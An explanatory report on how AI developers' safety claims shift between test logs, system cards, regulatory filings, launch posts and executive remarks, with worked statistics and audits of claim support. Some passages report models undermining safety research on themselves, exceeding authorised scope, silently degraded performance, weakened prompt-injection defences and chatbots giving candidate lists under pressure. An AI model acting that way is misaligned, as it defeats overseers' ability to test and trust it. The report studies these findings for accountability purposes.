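# Keeping safety claims consistent when one AI system is described to engineers, regulators and the public

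## The documents that describe one AI model

A company that builds an advanced AI model describes the model's safety in many documents. Its engineers keep test records, and its safety staff write long reports for publication. Its lawyers send papers to regulators and, if the company is selling shares, to securities authorities. Its communications staff write the announcement that most people see. These accounts seldom match word for word. They are consistent if an engineer, a regulator, an investor and a customer who each read a different one do not form incompatible beliefs about what the model can do and how well the company has contained it.

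### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but definitions vary. Sixteen companies made joint safety promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which are reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They loosely defined a frontier model as a highly capable model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model between the two thresholds can therefore have special duties under EU law but none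 under SB 53.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run under stated conditions. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from the model, such as a filter that blocks answers about weapons. A model may fail an evaluation with the filter off and pass it with the filter on, so a safety claim always applies to a specific configuration, which includes the model version, the safeguards switched on, the tools the model can use, and whether people reach it through an app or through an interface for software developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the text of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, includes this in its glossary, where "model" can cover many versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards.

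Developers set out in advance, in a policy called a safety framework, what they will test for and how they will respond to bad results. The framework's main component is the threshold, a level of ability or risk that calls for stronger measures. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans filters, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft.

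In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that these frameworks go by at least seven names. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Much of the shortfall came from wording like "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. If a threshold is vague, a company's later report that its model is below that threshold will be at least as vague.

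Even the central phrase of these frameworks, "catastrophic risk", has no fixed meaning. California law uses it for a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Anthropic reserves it in its own policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory meaning in separate compliance documents. Both definitions are public, but a reader who assumes that one document uses the other's definition will misjudge the scale of harm.

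### Who writes what, and for whom

The table sets out the usual pattern. Companies divide the work differently, and one text sometimes does two jobs.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Decision it informs | Does a law govern it? | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test records | Engineers and evaluators who run the tests | Safety and product teams, managers | Whether to fix, retest or release the model | Partly: some rules on keeping records | Explanation that an outsider would need |
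| System card | The developer's research and safety staff | Researchers, business customers, journalists | Whether and how to use or study the model | Partly: it may contain a report that the law requires | Training methods, full test material, details useful to attackers |
| Risk report | In-house risk experts, with approval from top executives | Executives, the board, staff, outside reviewers; the public in redacted form | Whether to go on developing and deploying models | Mostly company policy | In the public version, secret or dangerous details |
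| Safety case | Safety engineers | Whoever must accept or reject the argument for safety | Whether a system is safe enough for a stated use | No general duty for frontier models | Uses and conditions outside the stated ones |
| Filing with California | Legal and policy staff, from risk assessments | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Whether officials need to follow up | Yes | The evidence beneath the summary |
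| Model Report to the EU | Safety and legal staff | The European AI Office | Whether the company is meeting its duties | Yes; a voluntary code sets out one way to comply | Very little, apart from national-security material |
| Share prospectus | Executives, lawyers and bankers | Investors, the securities regulator | Whether to buy the shares | Yes | Test detail, and harms with no clear effect on the business |
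| Launch post | Communications and product staff | Customers, press, public | Whether to try or buy the product | General rules against deceptive marketing | Test conditions, uncertainty, weak results |
| Executives' public remarks | Executives, often unscripted | Public, politicians, investors | Opinion, policy, investment | General rules against misleading statements | Definitions and conditions |

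The system card and the risk report are easy to confuse. A system card is published with a model and describes that model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering every model it has released to the public and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The report must also give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which a system card usually does not do. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report and then pass it to the board.

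A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why its authors believe a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can be a separate document or part of one of the others. A prospectus is the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. In the United States, it is part of the S-1 filing.

Officials in Europe receive far more information than officials in California, although the two regulatory filings look alike in the table. Under SB 53, a large developer sends California a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This summary is exempt from the state's public-records law. A developer that follows the EU code gives the AI Office a Model Report with all the evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks. It includes how testers ran and scored each evaluation, and a comparison of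 the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can examine some of the raw behaviour themselves. The developer publishes a summary with high-level descriptions only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

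A single launch can produce several public accounts of a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI described its safety preparations in a post that left the details of testing to a system card. The company also published a safety overview of the model. Someone who read only the post or only the overview would have had an incomplete account, though perhaps an accurate one.

### From a two-page card to compulsory reports

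Model cards were originally meant to serve every audience with one short document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to concerns about bias by proposing that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each machine-learning model they release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such errors kept coming to light only after companies had deployed their products. A model card would therefore give the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, and test results broken down by groups such as age and skin type and by combinations of these groups.

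Mitchell and colleagues intended the card for at least seven kinds of reader, from machine-learning specialists and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use it to seek a remedy. They accepted that companies would withhold some information, such as proprietary training techniques, and expected corporations to disclose different amounts from academic groups. They also recognised that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes, and the format gives readers no way to check that accuracy.

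Documentation moved from models to whole systems with Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which presented a pilot card for the software that orders posts in an Instagram feed. Meta's reason was that a model rarely works alone. The same kind of image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and choose what to recommend in another, and readers learn little about either product from a card about the classifier. OpenAI adopted the name for its image generators. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) differed noticeably in content from the two-page original. It reported on preparations for release, including evaluations of key risks, measures against them, and "red teaming", in which outside experts try to make a system misbehave.

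Companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks at about the same time, in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them too. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies had joined by March 2025. Twelve companies had published a framework by then, and METR still counted twelve that December.

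The Seoul text is also an early agreement among developers that different readers should get different amounts of information. The companies promised the public transparency about their safety work, except where it would increase risk or give away commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would give trusted parties, including their home governments, the information they could not publish.

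Legislators then turned parts of this practice into law. EU duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties include technical documentation for companies that build products on top of a model, which adds another version for another audience. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Developers must now publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the largest must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law lets them do so inside a system card, so a card that began as a voluntary document can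 also meet a legal requirement. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

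### Good reasons for separate versions

Some of the differences between these documents exist because one text could not suit every reader. Length is the clearest example. Few customers will read Anthropic's August 2026 risk report before choosing a chatbot, because it is 186 pages long, as the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Readers also differ in what they can follow. A specialist wants to know how the testers scored an evaluation, while most other people need to be told what the score means. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that adding or removing a single word can invalidate a technical explanation, so a shorter version can become inaccurate without anyone intending it.

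Security is a stronger reason, because fuller disclosure can do harm. An exact account of how a filter recognises dangerous questions, for example, would help someone get past it. Trade secrets are a weaker reason from the public's point of view, though the law protects them. SB 53 allows a developer to redact passages before releasing a document more widely to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the company itself decides when either reason applies, and an outsider can't tell whether a redacted passage would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company.

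One report may exist in several versions. Anthropic has committed to showing the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest of its regular staff. Any outside reviewers get a version with only the cuts that the law or the company's legal rights require, and the public gets a more heavily redacted one. The table of contents in the public version of the first such report, from February 2026, lists one appendix only as redacted.

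Two documents can also disagree and both be correct if they were written at different times. A system card describes a model at launch, and the company may later change the model or its safeguards. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed addenda and updates for several members of the GPT-6 family alongside the original cards.

Whether a difference between two accounts of a model misleads someone who has read only one of them depends on what that reader needs to know. A public summary can leave out the technique that defeats a weapons filter without depriving its readers of anything they need. But if it reports the filter's success rate and omits that the filter is off for customers who use the developer interface, a business that builds on that interface will believe it has a protection that it lacks, even if every word is accurate. Anthropic's standard for its own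 redactions partly addresses this problem. It counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. However, the standard is based on what a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, and an investor or a hospital's purchasing manager may need different facts.

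## How a test result becomes a safety claim, and when two versions conflict

Most public claims about a model's safety begin as a logged count of attempts and bad answers. Several people then rewrite that count for different readers, each shortening it, before a customer hears of it. If each writer leaves out a condition that seemed obvious or dull, the last version can be wrong even though nobody lied.

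### The parts of a claim

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, names six parts that a reader needs in order to check a safety claim: the claim's subject, the scope within which it holds, the threat model (who might cause what harm, and how), the threshold for judging the evidence, the evidence itself, and the decision that rests on it. For a single test result, seven qualifiers cover much of this. The table shows them for an invented case in which a company tests whether its Model M will help people make chemical weapons and gets no harmful answers in 300 attempts.

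| Qualifier | In the invented test | What a reader may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.3 | The result applies to whichever version is on sale |
| Configuration | Chat app, weapons filter on, no tools | Customers on the developer interface have the same filter |
| Effort spent drawing out the ability | Two testers, three days, one message per attempt | A persistent attacker would also fail |
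| Sample size | 300 attempts | The testers tried many thousands of times |
| Uncertainty | The true rate could be as high as 1% | The rate is exactly zero |
| Threshold | The company's limit is 2% | "Below the threshold" means almost never |
| Date | 3 March | The test covered tricks that attackers found in April |

Some of the beliefs in the right-hand column might turn out to be true, but the test provides no evidence for them.

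A claim also changes in kind when its author judges a number rather than just reporting it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call a reported result, such as "No harmful answers in 300 attempts", descriptive. They call a judgment such as "Below our threshold" normative, because it supports a decision to release the model. Even to check a simple refusal rate on harmful prompts, an outsider needs the prompts, the rules for judging answers, the scoring guide and the exact version. Developers typically withhold the prompts and the raters' instructions, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues.

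### From the log to an executive's sentence

The testers' log for Model M contains all 300 requests, the answers, the grades and the exact version. It also shows that one grader marked a single answer as borderline before a second grader cleared it. Someone then writes a one-paragraph internal memo for a manager who knows the team. The memo's author includes the score, the version and the filter, but leaves out the borderline answer. The author also doesn't mention that the testers sent only one message per attempt, because the team always tests that way. Later writers will probably start from the memo, so they tend to miss these details unless someone goes back to the log.

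Suppose the author of the system card does go back. The result might then appear in four wordings, all invented:

1. System card: "On 3 March, testers sent 300 single-message requests for help with chemical weapons to version 2.3 in the chat app, with its filter on and no tools. They recorded no harmful answers. The true rate could be as high as 1%. Our limit is 2%."
2. Executive summary: "With safeguards on, version 2.3 gave no harmful answers in chemical-weapons tests and is below our threshold."
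3. Launch post: "In testing, Model M gave no harmful answers about weapons."
4. An executive, in an interview: "The model is safe."

Each cut has a sensible motive. Whoever writes the executive summary drops the date, the number of requests, the single-message limit, the chat app, the upper bound and the threshold's value, because senior readers want a conclusion. This step also turns a count into a judgement. The communications staff then drop the version and the filter, which mean little to most customers, and widen "chemical weapons" to "weapons" while tidying the sentence. The executive drops the test, and a claim about one kind of harm becomes a claim about all harms, including untested ones.

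Meanwhile, the company may have retrained the model. If it launches version 2.4 in April, even the system card's wording will describe a model that customers cannot use, though a reader who knows both version numbers can notice the mismatch.

### What zero in 300 means

If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1%. Suppose that the attempts are independent and that each has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. The chance of seeing none in 300 is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A higher rate would produce no harmful answers less than 5% of the time, so statisticians would put the 95% upper bound at about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

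If people send 10,000 such requests a day, an upper bound of 1% means the company could be giving out as many as 100 harmful answers daily. The real number might be zero, but 300 attempts are too few to tell. At a rate of 1%, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no harmful answer, and even that bound would allow for one a day.

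The rule also depends on assumptions that safety tests often don't fully meet. If the 300 requests were small variations on ten basic prompts, they might provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and the upper bound after ten attempts without a failure is about 26%. Real attackers differ from a random sample of users because they look for the requests that work.

OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives a real example of a zero result. It describes a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0% of cases. The sentence reporting these results doesn't give the number of cases. With 30 cases, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 10%, and with 3,000 it would be 0.1%. The wording also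 leaves unclear whether Astra, like Sol, ran without its safeguards. The fall from 48% is large enough that the improvement is probably real on any reasonable sample, but it doesn't show how rare the behaviour has become, which a business about to give the model access to its systems would want to know.

### Where the wording starts to mislead

The point at which Model M's result becomes misleading depends on the reader. For a regulator deciding whether the filter is good enough for a service with 10,000 dangerous requests a day, the executive summary is already misleading. Without the sample size, the regulator cannot work out from "no harmful answers" that there could be up to 100 a day, which would call for a different decision.

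A business that plans to build on the developer interface can still use the executive summary, because the words "with safeguards on" should lead it to ask whether its own product will have those safeguards. Nothing in the launch post would prompt that question. The earlier versions may leave out nothing that matters to someone who wants help with a cover letter, but the executive's remark might persuade that person to trust the model with a medical question as well.

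### Two scores for one model

Later accounts of a result can easily leave out the test configuration, even when the people who ran the test publish it prominently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goal for itself. It measures ability, not safety, but companies rely on ability tests when they report that a model is below a danger threshold.

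*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information it keeps from one request to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The test cost about $19,000 with the adapted harness and about $26,000 with the standard one.

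OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this over an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the standard software, which discarded its reasoning after each action, as The Decoder explained. OpenAI replied in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical set-up. ARC Prize answered that a standard set-up without features from any one provider keeps comparisons fair. By September it was reporting both scores, the standard one to show how models compare under identical minimal conditions and the adapted one to show how well a model performs with the tools its maker designed for it.

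The gap persisted in November, when the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, the latter a figure thezvi quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Two months of work on the model added 7.6 points on the standard set-up, while switching to the adapted set-up added almost 30.

Reasoning effort also matters, but only with the standard harness. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, the model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with that harness and never fell below 96.7% with the adapted one.

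A buyer choosing between two companies' models may want the standard score, but someone assessing danger needs the adapted one, because a capable attacker will use whatever set-up works best. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested skill at cyberattacks, a risk report with only the 70.3% figure would have understated the threat. The company would also have been tempted to report the lower score rather than the higher one, because a low score on a dangerous ability makes a launch easier to justify.

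OpenAI's launch post announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" in a sentence that does not name the test set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* said OpenAI had "declared the AGI era" based on that score. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn anything people can, at least as efficiently. It called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

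Even the testers' own tables can mix configurations. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The first number matches the standard set-up and the second matches the adapted one. Anyone who compares the two rows will credit the model with the whole gain, although part of it came from the harness. On the standard set-up alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. A separate page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, explains that a result may come from either set-up.

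### Voting answers on two interfaces

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, everyone agrees that the configuration changed the result. A dispute before the US midterm elections was harder to resolve because the two sides disagreed about whether the configuration had made a difference. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures, which come from a test of seven chatbots that the Dewey Square Group ran for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude, Anthropic's model, was wrong or out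 of date a third of the time.

A spokesperson for Anthropic said the testers had done some of their research through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit responded that it had separately compared Claude's answers on the two interfaces and found them similar.

Both statements can be true. A safeguard might be missing from the developer interface and still have little effect on whether the model knows when voter registration closes in Michigan. In that case, a headline that left out "partly through the developer interface" would do ordinary users no harm. If the web version was much more accurate, the same headline would mislead them. The non-profit's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic said only that the safeguards "may" differ, and a public list of which safeguards run on which interface would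 resolve that uncertainty.

One of Anthropic's statistics lost a qualifier on its way to the public. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week and gave its overall figures for Claude.ai, the consumer app. It put requests for advice on whom or what to vote for at about 0.01% of "US Claude conversations". That figure reached Bot Mutiny through the spokesperson and NPR without any mention of the app, so a reader could take it to cover developers' products too.

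NPR also ran its own test, which shows how much a result can depend on how hard the testers try. All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked. The reporters then told them that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given a list to at least some of the imaginary voters. "The chatbots refuse to recommend candidates" would have accurately summarized only the first round. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often the problem occurs, but it doesn't address whether the refusals hold up under mild pressure. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center said of a rule against recommending candidates that "it has to work every time".

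### Contradictions, half-truths and incompatible emphasis

Two accounts contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same version, in the same configuration, at the same time. Many apparent contradictions, such as the one between the scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, disappear once the reader knows those conditions. A real contradiction would arise if Model M's system card reported no harmful answers in the 300 attempts and a regulatory filing reported four for the same run.

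A half-truth is accurate as worded but misleads because of what it leaves out. The launch post for Model M is a half-truth for a developer whose customers will use the model without the filter. Half-truths are harder to catch than contradictions because someone who compares the two documents sentence by sentence will find nothing false in either.

Two documents have incompatible emphasis when both contain the important facts but their authors arrange them so that readers come away with opposite beliefs. Suppose that Model M's launch post opens with "zero harmful answers" and gives the 1% upper bound in a footnote. The risk report opens with a warning that the company cannot rule out 100 harmful answers a day, and gives the clean test result on page 40. Neither author has hidden anything, but a customer who reads the post will think the problem is solved, while a board member who reads the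 report will think it is still open.

Other differences are harmless, such as a gap in Astra's reported ARC-AGI-3 scores that would lead hardly anyone to choose a different model. A draft of OpenAI's launch post for journalists gave the score as 98.6%, while Fortune (2026) found 99.99% in the live version, whose introduction gives 99.9%. OpenAI told the magazine that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The difference may come from the test settings, since ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% with the adapted harness at the highest effort setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

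A difference between the short and long versions is harmful if a person who decided something based on the short one would decide differently after reading the long one. To apply this criterion, someone has to name the reader and the decision first. For example, a company choosing between Astra and a rival based on the 99.9% score might well change its mind on learning that the rival's figure came from the standard set-up. For incompatible emphasis, the criterion depends on what readers actually believed after reading the short version, and the surest way to find out is to ask a few of them. The criterion also catches summaries that are too alarming, such as a headline about a dangerous answer that testers obtained only after switching off every safeguard.

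### Whether every summary fails the test

Every summary leaves something out, and for almost any detail there is someone who would decide differently if they knew it. A chemist who knew how the graders defined "harmful", for example, might distrust the whole Model M result. Taken literally, a test that rejects summaries for such omissions would reject all of them, so it couldn't identify the bad ones.

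Materiality narrows it. A fact is material if it could change a reasonable reader's decision, and securities and advertising laws use versions of this idea. Here, a reasonable reader is a sensible member of the document's audience, making the kind of decision the document is supposed to inform. The chemist's private doubts do not count against a launch post, though they might count against a technical report written for chemists.

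Sometimes a calculation can show whether an omission is material. All four wordings for Model M leave out the answer that one grader thought borderline. If that answer was harmful, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, which is still under the company's limit of 2%, so a regulator applying that limit would reach the same decision. If there had been five such answers and all were harmful, the bound would be about 3.5%, and leaving them out would have hidden a possible failure.

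Lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out how a test was run, because even a short account can include it. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the programmer Simon Willison fitted both ARC-AGI-3 scores, both costs and the name of the adapted harness into one sentence of a blog post. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news article, reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in its opening summary and added that the model had reached it "only with a special test setup".

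Materiality still leaves the company much discretion, because its own staff decide who the reasonable reader is. They can also misuse it by clearing omissions one at a time. The date, the sample size and the single-message limit may each look too small to matter, even though a reader who learned all three would change their mind. The company therefore has to compare the whole short version with the whole long one, and the result is more trustworthy if someone from the intended audience makes the comparison. A launch post is the hardest case because parents, developers and investors all read it, and a fact that doesn't matter to one group may be decisive for another.

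If the qualifiers don't fit, the author can make a smaller claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" and apply it to evidence that is too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers. Researchers could still mention such evidence but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. The same approach works for an ordinary announcement. "In 300 tries, our chat app gave no harmful answers about chemical weapons" is only three words longer than the launch post's sentence about Model M, and developers can see that it is about the app.

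## How well system cards support their own claims

Readers have to take even a narrow claim, like the one about 300 tries in Model M's chat app, on trust unless the company also publishes its evidence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, gives three questions for checking a claim: what the company claims, what it tested, and why the test supports the claim.

An unsupported claim may still be true. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to make it cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. For each claim, it checks whether the developer's test was large enough to detect the difference that the developer called negligible. The audit describes none of the claims as false and several as very probably correct. Likewise, a low score in a study of safety claims means that readers can't check the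 claim, and doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

### How many claims readers can check

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Mahule graded the evidence for 412 published claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the remaining 42% or so in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

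The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. None of these are frontier system cards, so the 26.3% figure is weak evidence about a card from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, which is about what you get by treating all 412 claims as independent. But each document supplied four or five claims on average, and an author who supports one claim well probably supports the others, so the true range is likely wider.

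In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Using only what the developers had released alongside each claim, Chaudhury could directly verify about 13 of them (21%). The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test, and no access to the set-up in which it ran. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. With 61 claims, the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 33%, which would still leave at least two-thirds of claims that an outsider can't confirm.

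### From a test score to "not dangerous"

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their conclusions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores and concluded that their models' abilities weren't too dangerous. They usually didn't explain why those scores, some of them high, indicated safety, or what scores would have led them to a different conclusion.

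One of Stein-Perlman's examples is Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model did not yet give consistent or complete help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, and compared them only with the scores of earlier Gemini models. A reader could see that the new model was better than the old ones, but not whether it was better than a human expert. The reader also couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it would be safe even if it was stronger.

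Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the missing human scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Its results therefore don't meet a natural standard for ruling out danger, which is scoring below experts. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Answering questions well is also different from helping a novice make a weapon. Google's conclusion may have rested on the open-ended testing it also did with experts, but the published scores alone aren't enough to support it.

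The format of a test can also hide progress. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests that o3 was no better at troubleshooting laboratory work. After the report came out, the test's makers recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used but did not warn readers that the easier format might fail to show a difference between the two models.

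Stein-Perlman also criticised weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out what a model can do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous was correct, but the company's tests could not have shown this.

### A reassuring headline over worse results

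A card can also give readers the wrong impression even when it contains the evidence. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets, or configurations that the public developer interface doesn't offer.

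CAISS's more serious finding is that the card reported results that had got worse quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic included all of these results in the card, but CAISS considers the way it presented them the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did.

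In its launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. That statement came from an automated assessment of many behaviours. The overall level can stay the same while one behaviour gets much worse, so the two findings differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet would miss little by reading only the post, but a laboratory that plans to use Mythos 5 for safety research would need to see the institute's result first. It would also need the underlying rates, because a sevenfold rise from 0.1% is a much smaller problem than one from 10%.

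CAISS also criticised a safeguard on the development of frontier language models, which lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. The card disclosed this, but customers could not learn of it just by using the product. Anthropic later revised the card. The safeguard now hands such requests to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other safeguards do.

Those handovers also made outside checks harder. As *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains, Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they were grading. On the developer interface, the same trigger produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Some testers tried to score Fable 5 alone, while others scored the service customers get. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so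 independent testers could not check its scores.

CAISS found declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 similar to those in Anthropic's. It credits Anthropic with telling readers more than OpenAI or Google about how its model compares with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test answers during training. But it faults Anthropic for dropping some details about contamination that earlier cards had included.

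### Grades for whole companies

Two regular indices compare developers more broadly. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, measures against risk, and economic effects. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta dropped from 60 to 31. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the criteria changed between editions, so part of the fall may come from stricter criteria. The 13 companies formed three groups, with scores around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM came first (Stanford, 2025). Vishwarupe and colleagues report from the same index that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This gap matters more for safety claims than the average does, because a high test score may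 partly reflect memorised answers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades conduct as well as disclosure. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. (One sentence of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but the report's table lists a C, which matches OpenAI's score of 2.28.) All three did better on sharing information than on assessing risk. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and the other two got a B−, while all three got a C+ for assessing risk.

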